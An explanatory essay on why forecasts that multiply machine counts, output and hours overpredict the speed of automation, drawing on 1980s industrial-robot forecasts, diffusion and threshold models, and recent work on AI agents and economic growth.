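# Why production-capacity arithmetic overpredicts the speed of automation

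## How a forecast is built from machines, output and hours

Production-capacity arithmetic is a way of forecasting how much human work machines will replace. The forecaster multiplies the number of machines by what each produces in an hour and by the hours each will run, then divides by what one worker produces in the same period to get a number of workers. Economists did this calculation for factory robots in the early 1980s. Others have since done it for self-driving taxis, humanoid robots and, most recently, AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. These forecasts have usually predicted replacement too early, often by years, even when the multiplication was correct.

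### The formula

In symbols, the sum is

W = N × q × u / h

N is the number of units, which may be machines, vehicles or AI systems. The unit output, q, is what one unit produces per productive hour, and u is the number of productive hours a unit works in a year. One worker's yearly output is h. W is the number of worker-equivalents, where one worker-equivalent is the machine output that equals one worker's output over the same period.

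Forecasters often give u as utilization, the percentage of available time that a unit spends on productive work. A year has 8,760 hours, so a utilization of 50% makes u 4,380 hours. For a robotaxi, the natural measure is the share of miles driven with a passenger aboard, and for computer chips it is the share of capacity doing useful work.

A hypothetical company has 1,000 warehouse robots that carry totes, which are plastic bins for moving goods. Each robot moves 60 totes an hour and works 3,000 hours a year, so together they move 180 million totes a year. A person moves 100 totes an hour for 1,800 hours a year, or 180,000 totes. Dividing the robots' total by the person's gives 1,000 worker-equivalents, or one per robot.

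If the robots work 6,000 hours a year, W becomes 2,000. The forecaster has changed only u, not the number of robots or how well they work. If they worked all 8,760 hours in a year, W would reach 2,920. But robots working 6,000 hours a year need 360 million totes to move, and the formula has no term for the number of totes available.

Errors also multiply. A forecaster who overstates N, q and u by a quarter each, which is not much for a new machine, gets nearly twice the true figure. If all three turn out to be half what the forecaster expected, the 1,000 worker-equivalents fall to 125.

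Hunt and Hunt (1983), in *Human Resource Implications of Robotics*, did this calculation for the United States and stated their assumptions. They forecast that N, the number of industrial robots in American factories, would reach between 50,000 and 100,000 by 1990, up from about 7,000 at the end of 1982. Their interviews with robot makers and users suggested that one robot replaced one worker per shift, because robots of the time worked no faster than people. A robot's hourly output therefore equals a worker's, so the two cancel and the number of workers each robot replaces equals the number of shifts it runs.

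The forecast assumed two shifts a day because a robot that ran for only one generally did not pay for itself, most American manufacturers did not run three, and the machines needed time for maintenance. At two jobs per robot, the total was 100,000 to 200,000 jobs displaced by 1990. With three shifts, the same robots would have displaced 150,000 to 300,000.

### Why forecasters like it

Most of the inputs are public. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) announced in September 2026 that factories had installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025 and that 5 million were in operation worldwide. Companies also announce their production plans. Sellers (2026), in *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs*, quotes Elon Musk saying on an October earnings call that Tesla would need at least a year to reach an output of 20,000 Optimus humanoids a week. Multiplying that output by 52 weeks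 and two shifts gives about two million worker-equivalents for each year of production. Tesla expects to start selling the robot to other companies only around the end of 2027.

The same holds for computing. Future demand for tokens (the units of text a language model reads or writes, each roughly three quarters of an English word) is hard to estimate because it depends on what AI will be able to do and how widely people will use it. The supply of chips is much more concrete, as the research group Epoch AI notes in *Is a compute crunch coming?* So forecasters start from supply, where they have numbers, and tend to reduce the harder question of use to a guess about u.

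The calculation is also useful for ruling out impossible claims. Hunt and Hunt were answering a study by Pat Choate, who warned that robots and foreign competition would likely displace 10 to 15 million manufacturing workers and a similar number in services, much of it by the late 1980s. Even the most optimistic people in the robot industry foresaw no more than 150,000 robots by 1990. At two jobs each, those robots could replace 300,000 workers. To replace 10 million, each would have had to do the work of 67 people. Another forecast had 1.5 million technicians looking after robots by 1990, or ten per robot. The inputs don't need to be precise for this purpose, because an error of a factor of two in q or u cannot account for a claim that is thirty times too large.

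### From machines built to jobs lost

W is misleading when people read it as a prediction, because the calculation treats five different quantities between a robot factory and a shorter payroll as if they were the same. The hypothetical warehouse company shows how much these quantities can differ.

| Stage | Warehouse example | Where the rest went |
|---|---|---|
| Machines built | 1,000 robots | |
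| Machines deployed | 800 robots | 200 are in transit, in storage or with the firm that fits them out |
| Machines in productive use | 500 robots, moving 90 million totes a year | 300 are spares, on trial or awaiting repair |
| Tasks taken over from workers | 54 million totes, or 300 worker-equivalents | Conveyor belts used to move the other 36 million, or they are new business |
| Jobs that disappear | 100 positions | The company moved the remaining hours to packing and returns |

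When N is 1,000, the formula gives 1,000 worker-equivalents, but the company has 100 fewer jobs. The numbers are made up, but all of these gaps exist in practice.

The gap between building and deploying robots is large enough to complicate the statistics. Müller (2025), in *World Robotics 2025*, the IFR's yearbook, explains that many suppliers report shipments rather than installations, and that a shipped robot may still be in transit, in inventory or at the workshop of the integrator who adapts it. Humanoid robots are an extreme case. According to the market researcher IDC, cited by Sellers, makers shipped close to 25,000 of them in the first half of 2026, but only around 30%, some 7,500, went into real-world work. The other 70% or so went to research labs, schools, exhibitions and government data-collection centers.

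Estimates of that share differ. A second research firm, Smart Analytics Global, put industrial and commercial uses at more than 70% of the same half-year's shipments, according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share*. The two firms may define their categories differently, since a factory trial can count as industrial use or as research. A forecaster who takes N from Smart Analytics Global gets more than twice the result that the other firm's figure would give.

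Deployed machines may not be working either. The figure of 5 million robots "in operation" is mostly calculated. Müller's department adds up the last twelve years of installations, assuming that each robot leaves service after twelve years, for every country except Japan, whose industry association reports its own figure. The total therefore includes idle robots less than twelve years old and omits older ones that still work. Hunt and Hunt noted that car makers already kept one or two robots at the end of a welding line as spares.

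A robot may not be doing work that a person used to do. Hunt and Hunt expected robots to increasingly replace older fixed machinery, such as mechanical transfer devices, as well as people. They also warned that a robot bought to replace a worn-out one looks like new automation in the sales figures, although it takes over no more work from people. They cited the economist Bela Gold, who had studied technological change for more than 25 years and found that even major innovations fell far short of their expected effects. Gold attributed this to analysts looking at the new machine and neglecting the rest of the production process.

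The last gap is between tasks and jobs. Here, as in Hunt and Hunt's usage, displacement means the transfer of tasks from workers to machines, which may or may not lead to layoffs. Hunt and Hunt expected robots to displace 6 to 11 percent of operatives and laborers in the car industry by 1990, but they thought ordinary staff turnover would absorb the loss even there. They thought the people who suffered would be newcomers who could not get hired.

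They illustrated how misleading displacement can be when taken alone. If American manufacturing output had stayed fixed after 1978 while output per worker grew at its usual 2.1 percent a year, 4.6 million factory jobs would have disappeared by 1990 even without a robot revolution. They called the assumption of fixed output unrealistic, because output normally rises as production gets cheaper.

### What W measures

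W belongs near the top of the table. If N counts every existing machine and u is the hours each could run, W is a capacity ceiling, the most labor those machines could replace if all of them were kept fully busy with useful work. People who read the forecast in a headline usually mistake it for the bottom row, jobs that disappear.

Careful forecasters often warn that estimates of capacity don't show how soon jobs will disappear, but the warnings have little effect. In the early 1980s Robert Ayres and Steven Miller of Carnegie-Mellon University surveyed 16 companies that used robots. They estimated that the robots then on sale could in theory replace about 1 million factory operators, and that robots with rudimentary senses could replace 3 million, but added that this would take at least 20 years. Hunt and Hunt blamed misreadings of that work for part of the confusion about robots in the press.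 In 2025, Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimated that OpenAI had enough computing capacity for about 7 million digital workers, meaning AI software doing the equivalent of that many people's work. It explicitly warned that 7 million people were not about to lose their jobs.

The ceiling W applies only to the labor that machines replace directly, so total job losses may exceed it. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo studied American employment as robots arrived between 1990 and 2007. They found that each robot added in manufacturing replaced about 3.3 workers nationally, according to Robohub's *How many jobs do robots really replace?* Hunt and Hunt assumed two, but they estimated only the work a robot takes over at its own station. Acemoglu and Restrepo used changes in total employment, which include effects elsewhere in the economy.

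### Diffusion, and the time it takes

Machines also take time to come into wide use. Diffusion is the spread of a technology among those who could use it, and the diffusion lag is the time from when a technology works to when it is widely used. Hall and Khan (2003) note in *Adoption of New Technology* that inventions often look like single events, while diffusion is usually a continuous and rather slow process. Until many users have adopted a technology, it may contribute little. Adoption usually follows an S-curve, or logistic curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again near saturation.

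Numerically controlled machine tools, which cut metal by following coded instructions, show how slowly a new technology can spread. Hunt and Hunt reported that 25 years after these tools went on sale in the mid-1950s, they made up only 3 to 4 percent of metalcutting machine tools in the United States. They suited fewer jobs than enthusiasts had supposed, they required programming skills that workshops lacked, and many small firms thought them too expensive. Part of the expense was what economists call complementary investment, the spending on redesign, training, data and procedures that a new technology needs before it pays off. In slides for a World Bank conference, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan uses the electrification of factories to make the same point, that the spread of a technology requires changes to organizations and business models.

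Capacity arithmetic does not account for any of this. Sellers's article on humanoids reports that Tesla is aiming for 20,000 robots a week, but that the research firm Gartner predicts fewer than 20 companies will put humanoids into production in factories and supply chains through 2028.

### Two ways for the forecast to fail

Suppose the invented company's forecast was for 2030, and in 2030 its warehouses employ as many people as ever. One explanation is that an input was wrong. The factory may have delivered only 400 robots, each robot may have handled 20 totes an hour instead of the expected 60, or breakdowns may have limited the robots to 1,000 hours a year. Any one of these would cut W to 400 or less.

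The error may instead be in the step from capacity to replaced labor, even if the inputs were right. In that case, all 1,000 robots exist and could move 180 million totes a year, but the company has too few totes within their reach, keeps people on to handle items the robots drop, or uses the robots to ship more goods with the same staff.

These two errors can be told apart by redoing the sum after the fact with the machines that exist, what each can do in an hour and the hours each can run. If the new W falls far short of the forecast, an input was wrong. If it matches the forecast and people are still doing the work, the error was in the step from capacity to labor. Better engineering estimates would correct only the first kind of error in the next forecast.

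Idle hours caused by breakdowns are an error in the forecast's inputs, while idle hours caused by a lack of work belong to the step from capacity to labor. A shortfall in machines is harder to classify. A factory may build few robots because few customers want them, in which case slow diffusion affects N, the number of machines. Whether a forecast's N already allows for this depends largely on where the number came from. Hunt and Hunt based theirs on what they thought manufacturers would buy, already reduced for doubts about small firms, trained staff and finance. A figure based on a factory's planned weekly output makes no allowance for customer demand.

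## Models of why capacity is a ceiling and not a schedule

A forecast of automation needs a date, but W is only a ceiling and does not provide one. Economists and historians have modeled why actual use falls short of the ceiling, usually one reason at a time and often with a single equation. Some of these reasons permanently reduce the amount of labor that machines replace, and others only delay the replacement.

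### Five small discounts

Suppose the warehouse company with 1,000 robots falls short of its plan in five ways. The factory delivers 70 percent of the robots, the company gets 70 percent of those into service, they reach 70 percent of the planned speed, they run 70 percent of the planned hours, and 70 percent of the totes they move are ones people used to carry. The company then gets 0.7⁵, or about 17 percent, of what it forecast, which is 168 worker-equivalents instead of 1,000. At 90 percent on each count, which many managers would call a success, it gets 590.

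Forecasters tend to start from figures that are already near a maximum, such as a factory's planned output, a machine's rated speed or the number of hours in a year. Actual values can fall well below these figures but can't rise far above them, so most errors make the forecast too high. Multiplying the estimates together doesn't cause this bias by itself. If each estimate were as likely to be too low as too high, and the errors were unrelated, the forecasts would be right on average.

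How late the forecast turns out to be depends on how fast capacity is growing. If only a fraction f of the capacity gets used, and capacity grows by a proportion g each year, the forecast level arrives late by

delay in years = ln(1/f) / ln(1 + g)

If f is 17 percent, the delay is almost seven years when capacity grows 30 percent a year, 2.6 years when it doubles every year, and about nine months when it grows tenfold every year. An overestimate that makes a forecast about factory robots badly wrong may therefore matter little for a technology whose capacity is growing very fast, provided f doesn't fall in the meantime.

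### The arithmetic of the S-curve

The usual equation for diffusion is the logistic one:

da/dt = κa(1 − a)

Here a is the share of eventual users who have adopted the technology, and κ (kappa) sets the speed. Growth is slow at first because there are few adopters to learn from, and slow at the end because few people are left to persuade. It peaks at κ/4 a year, when half of them have adopted.

Under the equation, the odds of adoption, a/(1 − a), grow at the constant rate κ. The odds are 1 to 9 at 10 percent adoption and 9 to 1 at 90 percent, an 81-fold increase. The climb from 10 to 90 percent therefore takes ln(81)/κ, or about 4.4/κ years, which is 14.6 years if κ is 0.3 and 4.4 years if κ is 1. The climb from 0.1 to 10 percent takes longer, about 4.7/κ years, and during that time a working technology can look like a failure.

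Capacity arithmetic in effect sets a to 1 on the day the machines exist. Forecasters who avoid this mistake sometimes extend the early growth rate instead, which also overpredicts adoption. Suppose 1 percent of firms have adopted a machine and κ is 0.3. If adoption kept growing at its early rate, it would reach 100 percent after about 15 years. On the logistic path, only half of the firms have adopted by then, and reaching 90 percent takes another seven years.

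### Old machines and fixed costs

A firm that already owns a working machine has a reason to wait before replacing it. If machines last 15 years and firms replace them only when they wear out, about 7 percent of the stock comes up for replacement each year, so even a technology that won every sale would make up a third of the stock after five years. For industrial robots, which the IFR assumes last twelve years, the share replaced each year is about 8 percent. Wear can also be gradual, as in the growth model of *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), where 5 percent of all capital wears out each year. At that rate, half of today's equipment would remain after 14 years.

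Firms don't always wait for a machine to wear out before replacing it. Suppose an old machine and its operator cost $60,000 a year to run. A new machine costs $25,000 a year to run, plus $40,000 a year to pay off its price. The firm keeps the old machine, because $65,000 is more than $60,000 and it can't get back what it paid for the old one. When the old machine wears out, buying another like it would add $10,000 a year, for a total of $70,000, so the firm switches to the new machine. But if the new machine's price falls until paying it off costs $30,000 a year, its total cost is $55,000 and the firm should scrap the old machine immediately. A modest drop in price can therefore cause many firms to replace their machines at once, rather than at 7 percent a year.

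The same comparison applies to firms that have no machine yet. A firm gains by adopting when

savings per unit of work × units of work > fixed cost per year

so there is a threshold size, equal to the fixed cost divided by the savings per unit. Imagine a robot system that costs a warehouse $400,000 a year in software, redesign and engineers, and saves $20,000 for each worker it replaces. It pays only in warehouses where it replaces more than 20 people. If an industry has 100 warehouses with 100 such workers each and 2,000 with ten each, the robots could technically replace 30,000 people, and it pays to replace 10,000.

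The best-known use of this model concerns the mechanical reaper, which cut grain that farm workers had cut by hand. Obed Hussey patented a reaper in 1833 and Cyrus McCormick another in 1834, but American farmers did not buy them in large numbers until the mid-1850s (Rhodes 2016, *Reaping the Benefits of the Reaper*). The McCormicks sold 29 in 1843 and more than 5,000 in 1859. The traditional explanation was that the Crimean War had raised wheat prices. In the 1960s the Stanford economist Paul David argued that most farms had been too small to justify buying a reaper. Farms were growing, and the threshold size was falling because railroad building in the Midwest had made labor more expensive relative to reapers.

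The economist Alan Olmstead raised two objections in the 1970s. Farmers often shared a reaper, so the break-even calculation should count all the grain one machine would cut, not just the owner's. David had also assumed that the reaper of 1833 was as good as later ones, when it was crude and unreliable. In *Beyond the Threshold* (1995), Olmstead and Rhode examined data on early buyers and found surprisingly many small farmers among them. Local markets for reaping services had sped up the reaper's spread.

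The objections change what the fixed cost should be compared with, but a threshold still exists. The main lesson for forecasters is that sharing a machine can lower the threshold as effectively as a cheaper machine can. Forecasters can also mistake an S-curve in adoption data for evidence that farmers learned from each other. If the threshold falls steadily through a population with a few large farms, many mid-sized ones and a few tiny ones, the share of adopters follows an S-curve even without such learning.

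AI has fixed costs too. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) estimates them for computer vision, software that interprets images, using 420 tasks in 263 occupations and a survey of 3,778 workers and experts on how accurate each task has to be. When each firm pays for its own system, only work that accounts for about 11 percent of the pay for these tasks is worth automating. Most of this is partial automation, with people handling what the system cannot, because accuracy gets disproportionately expensive near perfection. When firms share one system, as farmers shared reapers, the share worth automating rises sharply.

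### The work that machines leave

Partial automation also limits how far output per worker can rise. Suppose software takes over 32 hours of a 40-hour job at no cost. If the worker spends the freed hours on the remaining tasks, the eight hours of work that only a person can do fit into the week five times, so output per worker can rise to at most five times its old level. In general, the limit is 1/(1 − s), where s is the share of hours automated. If checking the software's output takes a tenth of the time the automated tasks used to take, the limit drops to about 3.6 times.

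Extra capacity does not raise this limit. An employer with 1,000 workers whose hours are 80 percent automatable has 800 worker-equivalents of work to hand over, so computing capacity for 5,000 replaces no more work than capacity for 800. The limit doubles when the automatable share of hours rises from 80 to 90 percent, and doubles again when it rises from 90 to 95 percent.

Economists describe the wider economy in the same way, as a set of tasks. *Automation* (Restrepo, 2023) reviews a model in which making a car requires tasks such as designing, welding and assembling, each of which can be done by people or machines. Moving a task from people to machines has a displacement effect, because the people who did the task lose it, and a productivity effect, because the product gets cheaper to make. The productivity effect depends on how much cheaper the machine is than the worker. A machine that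 costs only slightly less than the worker displaces as many people as a much cheaper one but adds almost nothing to output. Acemoglu and Restrepo call such technologies "so-so".

How far cheap tasks can make up for scarce ones depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). At zero, tasks combine in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. At one or above, an unlimited supply of a single task could raise output without limit. Jones and Tonetti assume 0.3, so tasks are what they call weak links and the scarcest ones hold back the total. If machines become infinitely good at tasks that make up a share s of GDP, and nothing else changes, output rises by the factor

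(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software makes up about 2 percent of American GDP. Producing unlimited amounts of it would raise GDP by about 2 percent if σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, were 0.5, and by less if σ were 0.3. If cognitive work is a third of GDP, automating all of it would add a little under 20 percent at a σ of 0.3.

That result differs from the fivefold gain in the 40-hour job because the two calculations treat freed time differently. In the job, the worker spends all of it on the remaining tasks. Jones and Tonetti hold the other tasks fixed, so in their model displaced analysts do not become nurses or electricians. Real economies lie somewhere in between, depending on how readily people can change work.

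The result also depends heavily on σ. With the same third of GDP automated, output rises by half if σ is 0.5 and more than triples if it is 0.75. As evidence that σ is low, Jones and Tonetti cite estimates of how easily firms substitute capital for labor, and the history of computing. Computing power has grown enormously since 2000, yet the share of business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3 to 3.0 percent. They also calculate that, if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, at least 87 percent of later productivity growth in American private business would not have happened, because weak links elsewhere would have limited the gains from better machines for the old tasks. That figure is less certain, because they used ChatGPT to estimate which tasks had been automated and when. If the true pace of automation was half of what ChatGPT reported, their lower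 bound on how much faster machines improve than people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

The order of tasks within a job also affects how much time AI saves. Imagine eight one-hour steps, of which AI can do four, and suppose each handover to AI takes a person 20 minutes of setting up and checking. If the four AI steps come one after another, they need only one handover, and the person works four hours and 20 minutes. If they alternate with human steps, they need four handovers, and the person works five hours and 20 minutes. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) find that, in actual use, AI is more likely to carry out a step when it also carries out the neighboring ones.

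*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) shows that when the quality of each task affects the value of the others, firms may have to automate several tasks together or none. Adoption can then jump even though the technology improves smoothly. The paper concludes that forecasts which add up the automatable tasks overstate displacement, because workers put the freed time into the remaining tasks and do them better.

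### More work at a lower price

If lawyers needed only a tenth of their old hours for each case, their firm could dismiss nine in ten of them or take ten times as many cases. Gans uses lawyers in *The Last Ten Per Cent* to question a remark by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, that if AI does 90 percent of a job, everyone will do the other 10 percent. That is true only if customers want much more of the service. Bank tellers are the usual example of demand preserving jobs, since the spread of cash machines went along with more demand for banking and a reorganization of the tellers' work.

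Automation's effect on employment depends partly on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1 percent. Suppose a technology halves the labor hours needed per unit, and the price also halves. With an elasticity of 1, customers buy twice as much and employment stays the same. With an elasticity of 0.5, employment falls by 29 percent, and with 1.5 it rises by 41 percent. But labor is rarely the only cost. If wages are half the cost, halving the hours cuts the price by a quarter, and the elasticity has to be about 2.4 to keep employment the same.

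Restrepo's version of this calculation, for a single firm that automates, is

change in employment = (ε − λ) × productivity gain − share of workers' tasks displaced

where ε (epsilon) is the elasticity of demand for the firm's product and λ (lambda) is the elasticity of substitution between its tasks. Suppose wages are 65 percent of costs, λ is 0.5, and the firm automates a tenth of what its workers do. If the machine is 20 percent cheaper than the workers, the firm's productivity rises by about 1.4 percent, and ε must be nearly 8 for employment to hold up. If the machine costs half as much as the workers, an ε of about 3 is enough. Displacement is the same in both cases, so a better machine is, in this respect, a safer one for the people who work next to it.

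However, growth at one firm is weak evidence about the whole economy. An adopter that cuts its price takes customers from its rivals, whose workers may lose their jobs even if the adopter's workers keep theirs. Restrepo therefore warns against using comparisons between firms to judge the total effect on wages and employment. That effect depends mostly on the size of the productivity gain and on how easily displaced workers can move to other tasks.

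### The same total at different speeds

Levy Yeyati, an economist in Buenos Aires, has modeled what happens when they cannot move easily. In *Too fast to adjust* (2026) the eventual amount of automation is fixed, and only the speed varies. Adoption follows the logistic equation. If ī is the share of all work that firms will eventually automate, the flow of workers displaced each year, as a share of the workforce, is

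Φ = īκa(1 − a)

This flow peaks at īκ/4, and its total over all years is ī(1 − a₀), where a₀ is the adoption that has already happened. Only the peak depends on the adoption speed κ, so faster adoption raises the peak without changing the total.

In the baseline, ī is 35 percent and a₀ is 10 percent, so firms still have 31.5 percent of the workforce to displace. When κ is 0.3, displacement peaks after about seven years at 2.6 percent of the workforce a year. When κ is 1, it peaks after about two years at almost 8.8 percent. A headline that AI will take over a third of all work is consistent with both paths. Whether ordinary staff turnover can absorb the loss, as Hunt and Hunt hoped it would for car workers in the 1980s, depends on the peak rate.

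Displaced workers then join a queue for retraining, which has limited capacity. If U is the number in the queue, the number who complete retraining and find work each year is

M = Z(1 − e^(−ρU/Z))

where Z is the most the system can handle in a year and ρ (rho) is the rate at which people finish when there is no crowding, about 1.26 a year, or some nine and a half months each. When the queue is short, almost everyone moves at that pace. When it is long, completions level off at Z, however many people are waiting. Workers can give up and leave the labor force, for instance for disability insurance or early retirement, and more do so as the wait grows and as wages in the jobs they are retraining for come under pressure.

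With capacity Z at 2.6 percent of the workforce a year, which matches the slow path's peak, 8 percent of displaced workers leave the labor force on the slow path and 26 percent on the fast one. Those shares equal about 2.5 and 8 percent of the whole workforce. With half that capacity, 24 and 45 percent of displaced workers leave. Levy Yeyati tuned the model so that the slow path's 8 percent of displaced workers would match a 2024 American survey, so that figure is an input. The model's result is the increase from 8 to 26 percent, which depends on a value of Z that he chose as a scenario and did not measure.

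Speed also brings the gains from automation forward. In the main scenario, the faster path is worthwhile in terms of output only if full adoption would raise labor productivity by at least another 12 percent, or 7.2 percent if time outside work is given some value. An individual firm has no reason to consider these effects. Each extra worker displaced at the slow path's peak costs the others in the queue a combined 1.3 years of average earnings, and the firm that automates doesn't pay for it.

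### When the ceiling outruns the lags

Capacity can also be the limit. The labor that machines replace at any moment is the smaller of what existing capacity can cover and what adopters are ready to hand over. Suppose capacity starts at 0.1 percent of the work in question and doubles every year, while adopters are ready to hand over 1 percent at the start and κ is 0.5. Capacity is then the smaller of the two for nearly nine years, and during that time capacity arithmetic with the right inputs would forecast automation accurately. After that it overpredicts. By year ten capacity covers all the work, but adopters are ready to hand over only 60 percent.

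Rising capacity alone cannot push use past what adopters want. The stronger argument for fast automation is that κ and the cost terms can change. Plentiful capacity tends to get cheaper, and cheaper machines lower the threshold for small firms and make it worth scrapping old equipment early. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), competitive pressure to automate could intensify as computing grows and AI gets cheaper, although organizational friction, the work of connecting AI to existing systems and cost may slow adoption. The fixed costs that keep most of the vision tasks unprofitable also shrink for each customer when many customers share them.

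A technology can also make itself easier to adopt. AI that writes software can help connect AI to a company's old databases, and each firm that does this makes it easier for the next. To put this into the logistic equation, let κ rise with adoption, for example as 0.3 × (1 + 4a), so that it starts at 0.3 and approaches 1.5. The climb from 10 to 90 percent then takes 5.6 years instead of 14.6. A forecast based on κ measured in the early years would have predicted a much slower climb.

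Weak links can also be automated. If machines do a share s of a job, output per worker can rise to at most 1/(1 − s) times its original level. That limit is 100 times when machines do 99 percent of the job, and it disappears when they do all of it. In Jones and Tonetti's growth model, automation produces more ideas, and ideas produce more automation. If automation continues at its historical pace, economic growth in the model reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes around 2060, but only if machines eventually take over every task. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones says that growth speeds up only after the vast majority of weak links are gone.

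Optimists about AI mostly dispute when automation will happen. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces much of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes production bottlenecks. Bayesian Investor's blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) responds to a talk by Charles Jones. In Jones's fastest scenario, growth reaches 13 percent a year by 2040, while the blogger expects at least 30 percent, believing that automation will come earlier than Jones allows. They disagree about how fast s approaches 1, which the weak-link formula cannot settle because it takes s as given.

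### Where the numbers must come from

The other models also depend on inputs that are hard to measure. The logistic equation works for any κ, so the value has to come from outside the model. Data on earlier machines offer a range of values, but a technology that lowers its own adoption costs may fall outside it. The threshold model requires data on what firms actually spend on redesign and training, which rarely appears on an invoice. Levy Yeyati lists the lack of a measure of retraining capacity as his main empirical limitation.

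Early adoption figures are a poor guide to why a technology is spreading and how widely it will eventually be used. Adoption follows a similar S-curve whether it comes from falling thresholds or from firms copying each other, but a price cut would speed it up far more if the cause is falling thresholds. The eventual level is hard to estimate because it has little effect on early growth. Suppose κ is 0.5 and 2 percent of firms use a technology. Use is growing at 49 percent a year if all firms will eventually adopt it and at 45 percent if only a fifth will, a difference few surveys could detect. At 10 percent adoption, the growth rates are 45 and 25 percent, and a survey could tell them apart.

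## Forecasts of factory robots since the 1980s and what happened

Most forecasts of factory robots made in the early 1980s ended in 1990, so they are easy to check. The forecasters had little experience to go on. Nearly all of the about 7,000 robots in American factories at the end of 1982 welded, painted or loaded machines. Ayres and Miller (1981) reported in *The Impacts of Industrial Robots* that six firms had almost 30 percent of the robots in the country.

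### Where the figures for 1990 came from

Hunt and Hunt estimated how many robots manufacturers would use for each kind of task and added up the results, separately for the car industry and the rest of manufacturing. They forecast 15,000 to 25,000 robots in car plants and 35,000 to 75,000 in other factories. The range for cars is narrower because the car companies had announced their plans. General Motors, for example, had 302 robots in 1980 and planned to have 14,000 by 1990.

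They gave a range because small differences in growth rates compound. If 6,800 robots increase by 30 percent a year, there are about 55,000 after eight years. At 40 percent, there are about 100,000.

Engineers who had studied the question broadly agreed with Hunt and Hunt's estimate that a robot replaced one worker per shift. John Behuniak of General Electric warned managers that robots, unlike other automation, usually replaced people one for one. William Tanner and William Adolfson, who studied the car industry for the Department of Transportation, thought a robot replaced 0.9 workers and would replace 1.2 by 1990. Some people expected the rate to rise sharply once factories linked their robots together, but Hunt and Hunt did not think that would happen before 1990.

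With two shifts, the forecast implied that robots would take over 27 to 37 percent of painters' jobs and 15 to 20 percent of welders' jobs in the car industry. In the rest of manufacturing, they would take over only 1 to 2 percent of the work of operatives and laborers.

Most specialists expected more robots than Hunt and Hunt did. The Robot Institute of America, the industry's trade association, forecast 75,000 to 100,000. Figures from the investment analyst Laura Conigliaro implied 122,000, and figures from Paul Aron, an expert on Japanese robots at Daiwa Securities, implied about 95,000. A University of Michigan survey of experts implied 150,000, as did the growth rate predicted by Joseph Engelberger, who ran Unimation, the largest American robot maker.

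Other forecasts started from jobs. Pat Choate forecast that 10 to 15 million manufacturing workers would be displaced, between half and three quarters of everyone employed in American factories in 1978. His total included jobs lost to foreign production, and Hunt and Hunt complained that he never said how many would go to robots. Senators at a hearing heard a figure of up to 4 million jobs from the consulting firm Arthur D. Little. At two jobs per robot, that would take 2 million robots, twenty times the most that Hunt and Hunt thought possible by 1990. *Newsweek* printed an estimate that 800,000 Americans would be building robots by 1990, more than the whole motor vehicle industry employed at the time.

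### The count in 1991

The United States had 37,000 industrial robots in 1991, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Playing Catch-Up in the Robotics Race*. The trade association estimated that there were 53,000 by the end of 1994 (WardsAuto, *Record robot sales*, 1995) and about 158,000 in 2005 (Assembly, *Robotics industry had a record 2005*). The table compares each forecast with the 1991 count. The last column assumes steady growth between the counts.

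| Forecast for 1990 | Robots | Multiple of the 1991 count | Year the stock got there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunt and Hunt, low | 50,000 | 1.4 | 1994 |
| Hunt and Hunt, high | 100,000 | 2.7 | about 2001 |
| Robot Institute of America | 75,000–100,000 | 2.0–2.7 | about 1998–2001 |
| Aron | 95,000 | 2.6 | about 2000 |
| Conigliaro | 122,000 | 3.3 | about 2003 |
| Michigan survey, Engelberger | 150,000 | 4.1 | about 2005 |

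Even the most cautious forecast was about four years early, and the boldest were about fifteen years early. Sales forecasts were further off than forecasts of the stock. Conigliaro, Aron and the Michigan survey all expected 1990 sales of around $2 billion in 1980 dollars, but the Los Angeles Times reported that orders that year came to a record $517 million. The same three had also expected yearly sales of between about 21,000 and 33,000 robots, and Engelberger thought 40,000 possible. In the third quarter of 1990, American customers ordered 1,236 robots, a rate of about 4,900 a year.

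These counts are rough. *Computerized Manufacturing Automation*, a 1984 study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, noted that some data on robots came only from trade associations, whose own staff questioned the data. Ayres and Miller collected two estimates of the American stock of robots for December 1980, 3,200 and 4,000. But most of the forecasts in the table would still be wrong even if the counts were off by that much.

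Nobody counted the jobs that robots had taken over by 1990. If each robot did the work of two people, as Hunt and Hunt assumed, 37,000 robots would have displaced 74,000 jobs, against their forecast of 100,000 to 200,000. If each replaced 3.3 workers, as Acemoglu and Restrepo later estimated for the whole economy, the total would be about 122,000, within the forecast range. The forecast would then have been right by luck, because its displacement rate was too low and its robot count too high.

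The forecasts that started from jobs were much further off. American factories still employed more than 17 million people in 1990, so the net loss from all causes was a fraction of what Choate had predicted from robots and imports. The American robot industry employed 1,345 people in 1989, according to the Commerce Department's *National Security Assessment of the U.S. Robotics Industry*, while *Newsweek*'s figure for 1990 was almost 600 times as large.

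Forecasts of factory robots based on capacity arithmetic were too high by a factor of 1.4 to 4, while forecasts made without it were sometimes wrong by a factor of 100 or more.

### A better guess was available

Hunt and Hunt also compared robots with two earlier technologies. The number of digital computers in the United States grew by about 25 percent a year from 1961 to 1979. The number of numerically controlled machine tools, the technology most similar to robots, grew by about 15 percent a year from 1965 to 1981. Hunt and Hunt warned against reading too much into either comparison and forecast growth of 30 to 40 percent a year for robots.

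If Hunt and Hunt had used the growth rate for computers, they would have forecast about 42,000 robots for 1990. The rate for machine tools would have given about 21,000. The number of robots grew by roughly 21 percent a year, between the two rates and somewhat closer to that of computers. A forecaster in 1983 had no sure way to know which older technology to choose, but Hunt and Hunt's range was higher than either rate would have given, even though they were already more skeptical than almost everyone else in the field.

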